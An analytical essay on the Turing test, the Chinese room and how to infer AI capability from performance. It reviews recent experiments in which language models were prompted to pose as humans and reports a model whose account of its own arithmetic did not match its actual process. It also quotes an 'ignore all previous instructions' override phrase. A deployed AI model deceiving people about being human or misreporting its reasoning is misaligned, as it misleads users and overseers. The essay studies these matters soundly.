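In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounts for the time a reply takes to travel. A table the size of the universe would be useless, because a reply stored at the far end would take billions of years to arrive. A machine small enough to reply in time can store less, so the longest test it could pass falls to about 27 seconds, regardless of the age of the universe. At a more realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine a mile in radius could pass a test of only 5.6 seconds. In a blog post about the paper, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber calls a test this short "no Turing Test at all".

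These limits apply to a machine that can answer anything. A machine with a much smaller table might still happen to have the right replies for one particular interrogator. Shieber addresses this possibility with the *interactive proof*, an idea from computer science in which the questioner chooses questions partly at random. Anyone without the claimed ability could succeed only by luck, which soon becomes unlikely as the questions continue. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, red probably covers more than half of the board.

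If a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible lines of questioning, its chance of responding sensibly to more than three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16), according to Shieber's formula. This upper limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines of questioning and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

Real interrogators do not choose their questions at random. Many begin by asking how the witness is, so a table of common exchanges would cover a far larger share of actual conversations than of possible ones. Shieber points out that interrogators can also do better than random by basing new questions on earlier replies. His argument is therefore strongest when they adapt their questions this way, and weak when they stick to small talk.

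The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) suggests the simpler safeguard of limiting the machine's memory to within about a factor of ten of a human's, which would rule out giant tables. He compares Block's machine to one that stores the best move for each of the 10⁴⁰ legal chess positions and so never has to think about chess.

Block had already considered a similar amendment, which Dennett put to him in 1978. It would count sensible replies as intelligent only if the machine produced them without an explosive growth in the resources required. Block answered that this gives up the behavioural criterion, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. His objection seems right about Pruss's limit too. Shieber responds that, given the laws of physics, a long enough conversation reveals whether the condition holds without anyone opening the machine.

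Block's conceptual point therefore still holds, but his example is a much weaker objection to Moor's view that passing is *evidence* of intelligence. Someone who has watched a machine pass a long and varied test can rule out a complete table of replies, although the machine may have passed in some other unintelligent way. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's objection, and he gives his own example of passing without intelligence, a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by relaying each interrogator's messages to the other.

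### The Chinese room

Searle's example contains a set of rules, so Shieber's calculation does not apply to it. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Schank's program had general information about restaurants, so when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, it could answer that he did not, even though the story doesn't include that detail.

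Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle called this view "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a book of rules in English and three batches of Chinese writing. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story, and questions about the story. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises them only by shape. He becomes so good at following the rules that people outside cannot distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand any Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese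 either.

He later gave the argument a more formal shape. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of course notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Computer programs are purely formal, which means that they handle symbols according to their form alone (syntax).
2. Human minds have mental contents, which means that thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is enough to produce it.
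4. Therefore, running a program neither constitutes having a mind nor is enough to produce one.

The room is meant to make the third premise obvious. Another defense in the notes is that the same system of symbols can have infinitely many interpretations. The conclusion is about programs and leaves open whether a machine could think. Searle holds that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine would think too if it had causal powers equal to a brain's.

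### The systems and robot replies

According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

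Defenders of the reply can say that the man would now contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thinks this begs the question. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He says the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and the two sides disagree about whether that test is adequate.

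But Searle also assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by David Cole that casts doubt on this. Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons might find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English, since none of them did, but they would be wrong. The thought experiment shows that a component's lack of understanding is poor evidence about the whole, though it does not show that the room understands Chinese.

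Defenders of the robot reply accept that shuffling symbols in a sealed room is not enough for understanding, and propose connecting the symbols to the world. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, the computer would operate a robot that did something very much like perceiving and moving about. Its symbol for a hamburger would then have some causal relation to actual hamburgers. Searle answers by putting the room, with himself in it, inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

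Searle also says that the robot reply concedes his main point, because it adds causal connections to the program. This is fair as a point about programs alone. However, every program in use runs on a physical machine connected to something, so many real systems might still understand. And if the systems reply is correct, the robot could understand even if the man inside it does not, just as the room could.

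### Understanding and capability

The dispute over the Chinese room has gone on for more than forty years, but its outcome would matter little to anyone who wanted answers in Chinese, because Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. People outside who want to know if the man in the story ate his hamburger will get the right answer, whether or not anything in the room understands the question. Searle denies that the room understands but takes its capability for granted, whereas someone choosing a real system has to find out what it can do.

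In 1948 Turing wrote that he had devised a chess program as a set of instructions for a person to carry out by hand. The person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols are chess moves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the program as a forerunner of Searle's Chinese room. Philosophers can argue about who or what is playing, if anyone is, but the opponent mainly needs to know how good the moves are.

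Block's machine could pass the test while giving wrong answers, because its replies have to be sensible but not necessarily correct. If its programmers record what Aunt Bertha would say, the machine will pass as Aunt Bertha and repeat all her mistakes, so its medical advice will be only as good as hers.

Understanding still matters in ordinary life because it usually comes with capability. A student who understands long division can probably divide numbers that were not in the textbook, so a teacher who sees signs of understanding has reason to expect correct answers in new cases. Both thought experiments make this inference unnecessary because good replies to every question are stipulated. With real systems, the inference can fail. Language models, for example, sometimes explain a rule correctly and then misapply it.

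### Which argument applies to language models

A language model is too small to be Block's complete table. A model made up of a trillion numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of storage. By Shieber's method, a complete table of that size would cover only about nine words of conversation. A model that can keep up a conversation for an hour must compute most of its replies in a way that takes less storage.

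Models do memorise some of their training text, especially passages that occur many times. A model might therefore recite the answer to a famous puzzle but fail when somebody changes one detail. Such a model is closer to Block's hybrid of stored replies and tricks than to his original machine, and Shieber's argument from physics does not rule it out. Interrogators can guard against memorised answers by asking questions unlikely to appear in the training text.

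If Searle's argument applies to language models at all, it applies completely. He says it doesn't depend on the details of Schank's programs, so it doesn't matter that a model's rules came from training rather than from a programmer. In principle, a person could carry out a model's calculations by hand. For the trillion-number model, choosing one piece of a word takes roughly two trillion arithmetic operations, which would take more than 60,000 years at one operation per second. This is some reason to distrust the picture of a man leafing through a rulebook, although Searle would say that speeding up a process that lacks understanding doesn't give it any.

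Searle's argument applies equally to every program, so researchers cannot use it to distinguish a good model from a bad one. They can use Block's argument to do so, at least in principle, because it depends on how a system processes information. Block thinks that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and he objects to the memorising machine because its processing is too simple. He does not think complicated processing is enough, however, since he also denies intelligence to a machine that would imitate a person by computing the path of every particle in that person's body. Researchers can look inside a particular model to investigate what kind of processing it does.

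### Looking inside the models

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves. They then trained separate programs, known as probes, to work out the position of the discs from the numbers inside the model, and the probes were highly accurate. A successful probe does not prove that a model uses the information, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers to represent a different position. The model then predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

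The team also trained a version on data that excluded all games starting with one particular move out of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted legal moves almost perfectly in those games, which it could not have done by remembering them. This is good evidence that the model had a general method and kept track of the board.

Look-up and calculation can also occur together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the total. Another had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which would have sounded fine in Turing's game but was not the process the researchers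 had found.

Findings like these are relevant to Block's requirement because they show processing that goes well beyond matching a conversation to a stored one. Block never said how rich the processing must be to count as intelligent, so that question remains open. The findings would not persuade Searle, who could say that a pattern of numbers tracking an Othello board is just more syntax and that the researchers supplied its meaning. Someone who accepts the systems reply will probably see the same pattern as a small part of understanding.

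They also do not establish capability across the range of cases that matter to a user. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A model can also perform well without a coherent picture of its subject, as Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained models on directions from New York taxi journeys. The models nearly always gave valid routes, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those routes contained streets that do not exist and could not be built. Ordinary journeys seldom exposed the problem, but the models often failed to produce a valid route when the researchers forced detours.

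## What happened when machines took the test

Block and Searle could assume that their imaginary machines conversed as well as people, but real programs had to convince judges, and for decades they nearly always failed. Language models have since succeeded, though mostly when instructed to behave like a particular kind of person.

### Early contests

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, ran from 1991 to 2019. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026), the best entry each year won a bronze medal and several thousand dollars. Nobody won the additional prizes of $25,000 and $100,000 for programs that passed versions of the Turing test, although the $25,000 prize only required a program to fool half of the judges.

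In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), Stuart Shieber objected that the rules of the first contest took away the interrogator's freedom to ask about anything. The organisers had limited each conversation to a single topic and asked the judges not to use trickery. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", so its irrelevant replies could pass for playfulness. One of the human witnesses knew a great deal about Shakespeare, and three judges decided she was a computer.

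In 2014, at an event marking sixty years since Turing's death, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers announced that it had passed, but they had mistaken Turing's forecast for his criterion. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, which gave judges an innocent explanation for its clumsy English and the gaps in its knowledge.

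Language models soon did better than this. In 2023, about 1.5 million people played the online game "Human or Not?", chatting for two minutes with either a person or a model. Players who met a model recognised it only about 60% of the time. However, *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) points out that players had no human to compare the model with, and that some people pretended to be bots.

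### The first three-party pass

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) was the first paper to report good evidence of a machine passing the three-party version of the test. It appeared as a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in May 2026 with an additional experiment.

The participants were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as witness. The interrogator had five minutes to question two witnesses, shown side by side on a split screen. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, in which a typical conversation had only about eight messages.

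Four machines took the test: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The three language models received background information, including recent news and the rules of the game. The software delayed each message by roughly 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

In some games, the only further instruction was to convince the interrogator that the model was human. In others, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received a persona prompt describing a bit of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. This character left out full stops and apostrophes, usually wrote fewer than five words, and used some slang. The prompt also said the character did not know much about the world and should not pretend to. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had worked best when they tried five prompts and seven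 models on visitors to their website.

| Machine witness | Win rate, students | Win rate, online participants | Win rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

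The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, despite being built sixty years later. GPT-4o never had the persona prompt, so its last place is weak evidence of how well it could have done.

The students were harder to fool than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. LLaMa's 56% averages the results from both groups, which is why it looks like a near-perfect tie with the human witnesses. Students chose LLaMa slightly less often than the person, while online participants chose it significantly more often.

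### Why 73% is not indistinguishability

If interrogators could not tell a machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the human in about half of its games. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73%, so they must have noticed some difference between the two witnesses but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing their verdicts would have correctly identified the machine 73% of the time.

GPT-4.5 still meets the usual criterion, because interrogators who choose the person in only 27% of games cannot reliably identify the person. But Jones and Bergen also describe the test as one of indistinguishability, and a machine that is chosen as the human too often does not meet that standard, even though it is also said to "pass".

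Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never outperform humans at being human, so a win rate above 50% shows that the researchers ran the experiment incorrectly. That seems too strong, because attentive, well-instructed interrogators can still have mistaken ideas about how people write. If they expect a stranger online to be terse and a little ignorant, a machine that plays that character will beat a real person who writes in careful sentences.

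The 73% therefore partly measures what interrogators in early 2025 believed about how machines write. If they had known that the machine was usually the one writing in lower-case slang, the same conversations could have produced a very different score.

### Why a 50% result needs a control

A win rate near 50% can also be misleading, because interrogators who clicked at random would produce it against any machine, including one that typed nonsense. Jones and Bergen therefore needed evidence that their interrogators were trying and that five minutes was long enough to notice a difference between a machine and a person.

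Interrogators chose the person over ELIZA in 77% of games, which they would not have done by clicking at random. Inattention alone therefore cannot explain why the same interrogators failed to pick out the person against LLaMa.

ELIZA's 23% is still surprisingly high. If interrogators always recognised ELIZA when they tried and guessed the rest of the time, they must have guessed in 46% of games for it to win 23%. Rahimov and colleagues treat the figure as a sign that the experiment was unsound. But the interrogators' explanations suggest that many were not guessing. Several expected a machine to be polite and helpful, so they chose ELIZA as the human because they found it sarcastic or hostile. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

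A tie has problems that the control does not solve. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, especially when there are few games. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford raised this problem in 1995, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. An average can also hide differences between interrogators. If half were always right and half always wrong, the win rate would be 50%, although every one of them could tell the witnesses apart.

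### More time and stricter rules

Five minutes is a short time for two conversations, and Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new people from Prolific, who completed 396 games. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56% when given a persona prompt, while ELIZA won 17%.

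Comparing GPT-5's 59% with GPT-4.5's 73% doesn't show whether the extra ten minutes helped interrogators, because these are different models. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison. Measured against the earlier Prolific group rather than the overall figures, LLaMa fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. The extra time probably helped, although different people took part and some of the fall may be chance. Interrogators still could not reliably pick out the person against either of the newer models.

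In a study first released in 2025 and revised in August 2026, Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got a very different result. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they put the interrogator and the witnesses in separate rooms, let everybody practise, and let each game continue until the interrogator was ready to decide. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in 36 of 37 games.

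The team also played Turing's original game between a man and a woman, which almost nobody had done as part of such a test. The men fooled the interrogators in 21 of those 37 games (57%). On Copeland's reading of the rules, a machine has to match that score, but GPT-4-Turbo won only once (3%).

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that a machine has passed are premature, and suggest that shorter time limits may explain the earlier successes. Their own data give this explanation little support, because games with a computer lasted 14 minutes on average and longer ones were not significantly more likely to end in a correct answer. The prompt may have mattered more. It called for formal answers of up to two sentences with frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat and almost the opposite of the terse slang that had worked for GPT-4.5. The experiment shows that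 one older model failed badly with one prompt, which is compatible with newer models passing with other prompts.

A later experiment in Finland makes it even less likely that short games explain the passes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit, and their games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and because everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Yet in 36 games, 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

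The interrogators did no better than chance, but with only 36 games, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, by a rough calculation. The experiment did not include a weak machine like ELIZA for comparison. The experimenters also told the model how long the human's answer was and asked it to write about the same amount, which removed length as a possible clue.

### The same model under two designs

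Rahimov and colleagues wanted to know how much of a machine's success is due to the test being easy. They used one small language model throughout, Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, compared with 405 billion in the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen tested.

In their simple test, each participant chatted for two minutes with one partner, always the machine, and then said whether it was human. The enhanced test lasted five minutes and put a person and the machine side by side. The researchers also quizzed participants on the instructions and paid both humans a bonus if the interrogator answered correctly. They ran each test with and without prompting the model to act like a person with emotions, sarcasm and occasional typing mistakes.

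| Correct verdicts | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Without persona prompt | 68% | 93% |
| With persona prompt | 44% | 71% |

Each figure comes from only 29 to 41 games, and the enhanced test changed several things at once, so the results can't show which change helped most. Still, the share of judges who mistook the same model for a human varied widely, from 7% to 56%, depending on the test design and the prompt.

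The lower right-hand figure shows that, with the persona prompt, this very small model won 29% of five-minute, three-party games, just short of the 30% in Turing's forecast. In the other study, the much larger GPT-4o won 21% without a persona prompt. The studies had different participants, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that a more capable model will win if its manner is wrong.

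### What interrogators asked and noticed

Dennett's defence of the test assumed that interrogators would roam over difficult subjects. Most of the people in Jones and Bergen's study asked witnesses about their day. They made small talk in 61% of games, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (One game could fall into several categories.)

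The reasons for their verdicts were similar. The largest group of reasons (27%) concerned writing style, such as a typing error, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Many interrogators said they just had a feeling. Few mentioned anything an examiner would normally treat as a sign of intelligence.

Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried to override the model's instructions with a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few interrogators tried either. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something that a machine would know. People often lack such knowledge, so ignorance is a useful clue, and a persona prompt can use it to make a model seem human.

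In the Finnish experiment, judges explained their choice after every question. They mentioned colloquial language in 23 cases, always as a sign of a human author, and were right only twice. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The first witness said not to stress so much about what others think, in casual spelling and with a comma missing. The second recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge chose the first as the human because of the spelling and the missing comma, but the second was the person.

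Judges who relied on language did worse than chance overall, while those who looked for known weaknesses of language models did somewhat better. The final result was near 50% because some clues helped the judges and others misled them, and the effects roughly cancelled out. In earlier imitation games between people, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders to a group often got its way of speaking wrong.

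Jones and Bergen considered whether their models had passed by using superficial tricks such as slang and lower-case letters. They thought this could not be the whole explanation, because a winning machine has to seem more human than the person beside it. The Finnish example weakens that argument, because when both witnesses answer reasonably, a missing comma can settle the choice between them. But the machine has to answer reasonably first, which a program like ELIZA usually cannot do.

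### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

The largest set of results comes from tests in which most judges could not ask questions. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) reports 72,191 such tests. The researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including captioning pictures, associating words and holding a conversation. Another 1,916 people then tried to say which responses came from a machine.

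Judges found it hard to tell machines from humans. The study's preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports that they recognised human contributions to conversations as human 66% of the time, but machine contributions as machine-made only 47% of the time. Their average accuracy was about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges called conversations between two people human 64% of the time, and conversations between two copies of Blenderbot, an older chatbot, human 67% of the time.

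Judges were much better at identifying the machine when they could question it. In an earlier version of the study, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) also ran a live game in which the interrogator questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo together. Interrogators identified the machine every time, even though other judges had found transcripts of a closely related model quite convincing. The interrogators could choose personal subjects and follow up a suspicious answer, whereas the other judges could only read someone else's conversation about sport or films. This supports Shieber's claim that the test gets its strength from interaction.

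In the published version of the study, interrogators in the live game no longer always identified the machine when it was LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct with its safeguards disabled. Safeguards are part of how a model usually responds, so this one may have been easier to mistake for a person without them.

Zhang and colleagues also trained simple computer programs to do the judging, and these generally did better than people. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because in most of the tests the programs had learned from labelled examples and the people had not. Even so, the programs' success means the responses contained differences that most human judges missed.

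### Imitating someone the judge knows

A persona prompt usually describes a stranger, so the interrogator cannot compare the machine's answers with those of a person they know. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, made the task harder by having a machine imitate one of the paper's authors in front of his friends. Their system used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a personality questionnaire, a short autobiography, and an archive of about 434,000 messages from the author's conversations.

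In ten rounds, the interrogator had to choose between this system and a friend pretending to be the author, and chose the system seven times. In another twenty rounds, the system competed against the author himself, and the interrogator chose the author thirteen times. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but there were too few rounds to show that the imitation was perfect. The second result is compatible with friends recognising the author anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time.

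Wellyanto and colleagues separate three claims that are easily confused. A machine may beat a human impersonator, beat the real person, or be indistinguishable from that person. Only the last claim predicts that interrogators will choose the machine half the time.

The system sometimes gave itself away by overdoing the imitation. Friends noticed that it used too many emojis, and one saw it open three messages with "Yo bruh" in the same format. Another called it incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't argue back, because the author would have. Exaggeration is less of a risk with strangers, who can only compare a witness with their general idea of a person.

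### A test of humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is a test of humanlikeness and measures intelligence only indirectly. Their own comparison is good evidence for this. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and arithmetic ability in the games where it won 36% of the time as in those where it won 73%. Changing only the instructions about its manner took it from a clear failure among the students to a clear pass. An interrogator who judged GPT-4.5 more intelligent in the second set of games would have been wrong.

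Many of those instructions told the model to show less ability. Hayes and Ford complained in 1995 that the test rewards deception and human error, which makes it a poor goal for people trying to build useful machines. Recent prompts seem to illustrate their complaint. One that Jones and Bergen wrote for GPT-4 in an earlier study included "You're pretty bad at math". The Finnish prompt said that the aim was not to appear intelligent or helpful. It allowed the model to forget details and change its mind, and warned it against understanding everything too quickly. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a human would.

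In the American experiments, the researchers supplied most of the knowledge about which mistakes would make a model seem human. Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish result casts doubt on this, at least for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to a model, asked it to write the persona prompt, and used the result with only the instruction about length added. A program that can work out for itself that it should seem forgetful has an impressive grasp of what people expect, even though its forgetfulness is feigned.

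In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), Robert French objected that the test favours anyone who has lived as a human. He imagined an interrogator asking witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal. People have opinions about such things because of associations they have picked up over a lifetime and cannot explain. The interrogator would put the questions to many people beforehand, then see which witness's answers were closer to theirs.

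The evidence on whether such questions expose machines is mixed. Language models can learn many human associations from text without any lived experience. In Zhang and colleagues' word-association task, people recognised a machine's associations as machine-made only 47% of the time, so such questions would give an ordinary interrogator little help. But French's interrogator had survey results, and so was more like the trained programs that acted as judges in that study, which did find differences.

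Questions about lived experience have also had uneven results. They were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's study, and judges in the Finnish experiment who looked for signs of a body in a physical place did no better than chance. However, Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model's answers had the right slang and facts but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. The expert climbers seem to have had the kind of knowledge French had in mind, and to have known what to ask.

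Seeming human is still not trivial. Segersven and Henttonen argue that passing among Finns takes cultural competence, which people normally acquire by living in a community for years. Following a persona prompt also takes considerable ability. GPT-4.5 won more often than LLaMa with the same prompt, so the results depended on the model as well as the persona.

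## Performance and capability

The persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate changed what the model did in the games without teaching it anything. Performance is what a system does when someone observes it. Capability, which Dennett calls competence, is what the system can do reliably across the cases that matter. Which cases matter depends on the user. A translation program that handles menus but garbles contracts is capable enough for a tourist but not for a lawyer.

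People cannot observe capability directly, so they infer it from performance. They can overestimate a system that does well for a reason that will not hold in other cases, or underestimate one that does badly because something about the test hindered it.

### Clever Hans

The classic example of good performance without the capability is Hans, a horse in Berlin who in 1904 answered questions by tapping with his right forefoot. He seemed able to add, read, spell, and name the day of the week for a given date. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, let other people question the horse, and Hans answered several of them correctly too, so it seemed unlikely that von Osten was using a trick.

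In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes testing these abilities in some trials where the questioner knew the answer and others where nobody present did. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Once both men knew the total, they repeated the sum.

| Task | Right when nobody knew the answer | Right when the questioner knew it |
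|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |

Hans did slightly better on the calendar, with 4 right out of 14. But the horse's keeper was present during those trials and knew the answers to those four.

Pfungst then looked for how the answers reached the horse. Hans did just as well when Pfungst did not even think of the question, which counted against von Osten's belief that Hans could hear questions spoken inwardly. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 6% of 35 trials when he could not see the questioner and in 89% of 56 trials when he could. His success when he could see the questioner shows that the blinders had not simply upset him.

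Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements unintentionally. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

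Some of the horse's most humanlike behaviour had the same cause. When the jerk came a little late, Hans had already begun another tap, and he drew his foot back before it touched the ground. This made him look like a pupil who had caught himself about to make a mistake.

Hans could not do arithmetic, but he had a remarkable ability to react to movements that most human observers missed. He could answer a sum only if someone had already worked it out. More demonstrations of the usual kind would never have revealed this, because the questioner always knew the answer. Pfungst needed a test in which a horse that could add would give different answers from a horse that could only read people.

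### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Examinations for people also depend on an assumption about what, other than understanding, could produce a right answer. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that examiners can judge someone's understanding from a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a question or two will expose it.

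Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, into valid and invalid. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that nobody with a mistaken human interpretation would get entirely right, so a person who answers them all correctly must have *f*\*. But a language model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still misclassify other text. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the legendary sham villages. On their account, a test designed for people is valid for a model only if every way the model might misunderstand the concept is also a way people might.

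In their main experiment, the keystone was a correct definition. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. The models then had to use the concepts by saying whether an example fitted, writing an example under set constraints, or editing one so that it did or did not fit. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then said correctly that the word did not rhyme.

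After correctly defining a concept, the models still misclassified about 27% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues report this error rate as 0.55 because they double it so that 1 represents guessing. The models also failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Results varied widely by model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the writing tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%.

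*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling inflates the rates. That is a fair criticism of the classification rates, but the post also halves the writing and editing rates, which the researchers had not doubled. Its better objection is that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and the study had no human comparison group. Without one, the study cannot show that the pattern is as alien as the researchers claim. It does show that a correct definition from one of these models was poor evidence that the model could use the concept.

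Another experiment avoided the need for a fair human standard by comparing each model with itself. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, which works through problems in writing before it answers, did so in under 2%. However, when models had to write new questions, answer them and mark the answers, o3-mini's marks were wrong about a third of the time, slightly worse than average. That test included answers that the model had tried to make slightly wrong, so some of the apparent marking errors may have been failures to produce a wrong answer on request.

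These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Researchers have since used different tests and found related gaps in newer models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) covers 15 models and 400 scenarios about people's rights and circumstances. Every model scored higher for understanding a person's situation than for working out what the situation allowed the person to do. The second score was 24% lower on average, but only 5% lower for the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

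*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models recognise acceptable answers with how well they list them all. In the simplest version, with the models' written reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 26 points lower at listing than at judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8 points lower. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and the gap practically disappeared. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that GPT-5.1 lacked an ability it had.

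### When the test hides an ability

Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, or underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, which suffers when the speaker is tired or distracted. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), following Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, applies the distinction to language models and gives the example of models that miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry". A model receives the word as one or more chunks of text rather than as ten letters, so its mistake is weak evidence that it cannot count.

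A model's failure to count letters is good evidence that it cannot be relied on to do so, which is all that matters to someone who needs letters counted. The distinction between performance and capability can also become an excuse, since a defender of the model can blame any failure on the conditions. The remedy is to reverse Pfungst's method by removing the supposed obstacle and checking whether the ability appears.

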